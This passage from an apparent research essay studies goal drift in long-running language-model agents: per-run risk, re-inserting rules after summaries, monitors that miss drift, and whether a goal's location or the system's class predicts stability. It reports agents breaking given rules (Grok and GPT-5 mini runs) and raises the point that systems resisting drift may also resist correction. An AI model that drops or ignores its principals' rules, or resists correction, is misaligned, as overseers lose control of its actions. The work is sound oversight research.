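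The risk of losing the goal can also differ between runs. Suppose 90% of runs never lose the goal and the other 10% lose it with probability 0.01 at each step. The average risk at the first step is again one in 1,000, but after 1,000 steps 90% of runs still have the goal, compared with 37% if every run had the same steady risk. In one experiment by Saebo and colleagues, one of the ten Grok runs broke the rule at every step and the other nine never did. This looks more like a difference between runs than a steady risk, though one bad run is too little evidence to be sure.

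The risk can also be concentrated at particular moments, most obviously at a summary, so a check immediately after each summary should help more than one every 100 steps. Chen tested a version of this in which the outer loop keeps an exact copy of the rules and inserts it after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0%.

Checks are also imperfect. If each check catches drift only half the time, at random, the chance of being off-goal levels off at about 17% just before a check, instead of 9.5%. If the checks always miss the same kind of drift, the chance of that drift keeps rising. A check that compares the agent's behaviour with the latest summary would miss any goal the summary had dropped, so the check needs the goal's original wording. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift builds up through steps that each look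 plausible, so a check may find it only after a lot of wasted work. The paper describes training a second agent to watch the run and intervene.

### Does class or location predict stability better?

A chess program with a hand-written search has its objective written in code. No position on the board can change the definition of checkmate, so the program will still be playing to win after a million moves unless someone edits it. This makes fixed search seem more stable than language-model loops.

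Trained policies don't fit neatly into such a ranking. The CoinRun agent's weights were fixed after training, and it kept running to the right whatever happened to the coin. A language model's weights are usually fixed during a run too, but it may receive its goal in a prompt, and its own replies become part of its input. Although both are trained policies, only the language model can lose its goal because of a bad summary. The CoinRun agent is harder to correct, because developers would have to retrain it.

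Loops also differ in whether they correct a model that strays from the goal. If FunSearch's model misinterprets its prompt, the evaluator gives the resulting programs low scores and the outer loop discards them. An agent that sends emails has no such protection, because each action takes effect immediately. An evaluator also can't enforce a requirement it doesn't measure. In Salle and colleagues' experiment, the tests measured how well the new program worked, but the rule against using the internet was only in the context.

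So far, there is better evidence that the goal's location matters than that the class of system does. Chen moved a rule between places while keeping the models and the loop the same, and the rise in violations ranged from 0 to 50 points. No comparable experiment varies the class of system while keeping the location fixed.

But where a goal is held mainly predicts whether it survives, and a system can ignore a goal that survives. Saebo and colleagues put their rule in the system prompt, where Chen found no loss, and GPT-5 mini still broke it in every run by the ninth task. Whether a system acts on a surviving goal seems to depend more on its training and the rest of its context. Arike and colleagues caution that they tested only goals given in prompts, so their results may not apply to goals acquired in training.

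To compare the effects of class and location, researchers could build three systems on the same model: the model acting alone, the model in a fixed loop like FunSearch's, and an agent that runs its own search. They would put the same rule in each of the four places in turn, omitting the outer loop for the model acting alone, which has none. They would first match the systems for how well they follow the rule, then expose them all to the same opposing messages for at least 1,000 steps. At each step they would record whether the rule was still where they had put it and, separately, whether the system obeyed it.

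If location matters more, moving the rule from the context to the evaluator should reduce drift by a similar amount in both loops. If class matters more, the systems should differ even when the rule is in the same place. The researchers should also replace the rule with its opposite halfway through some runs and count the steps until the system's behaviour matches the new rule, because a system that resists drift may also resist correction.
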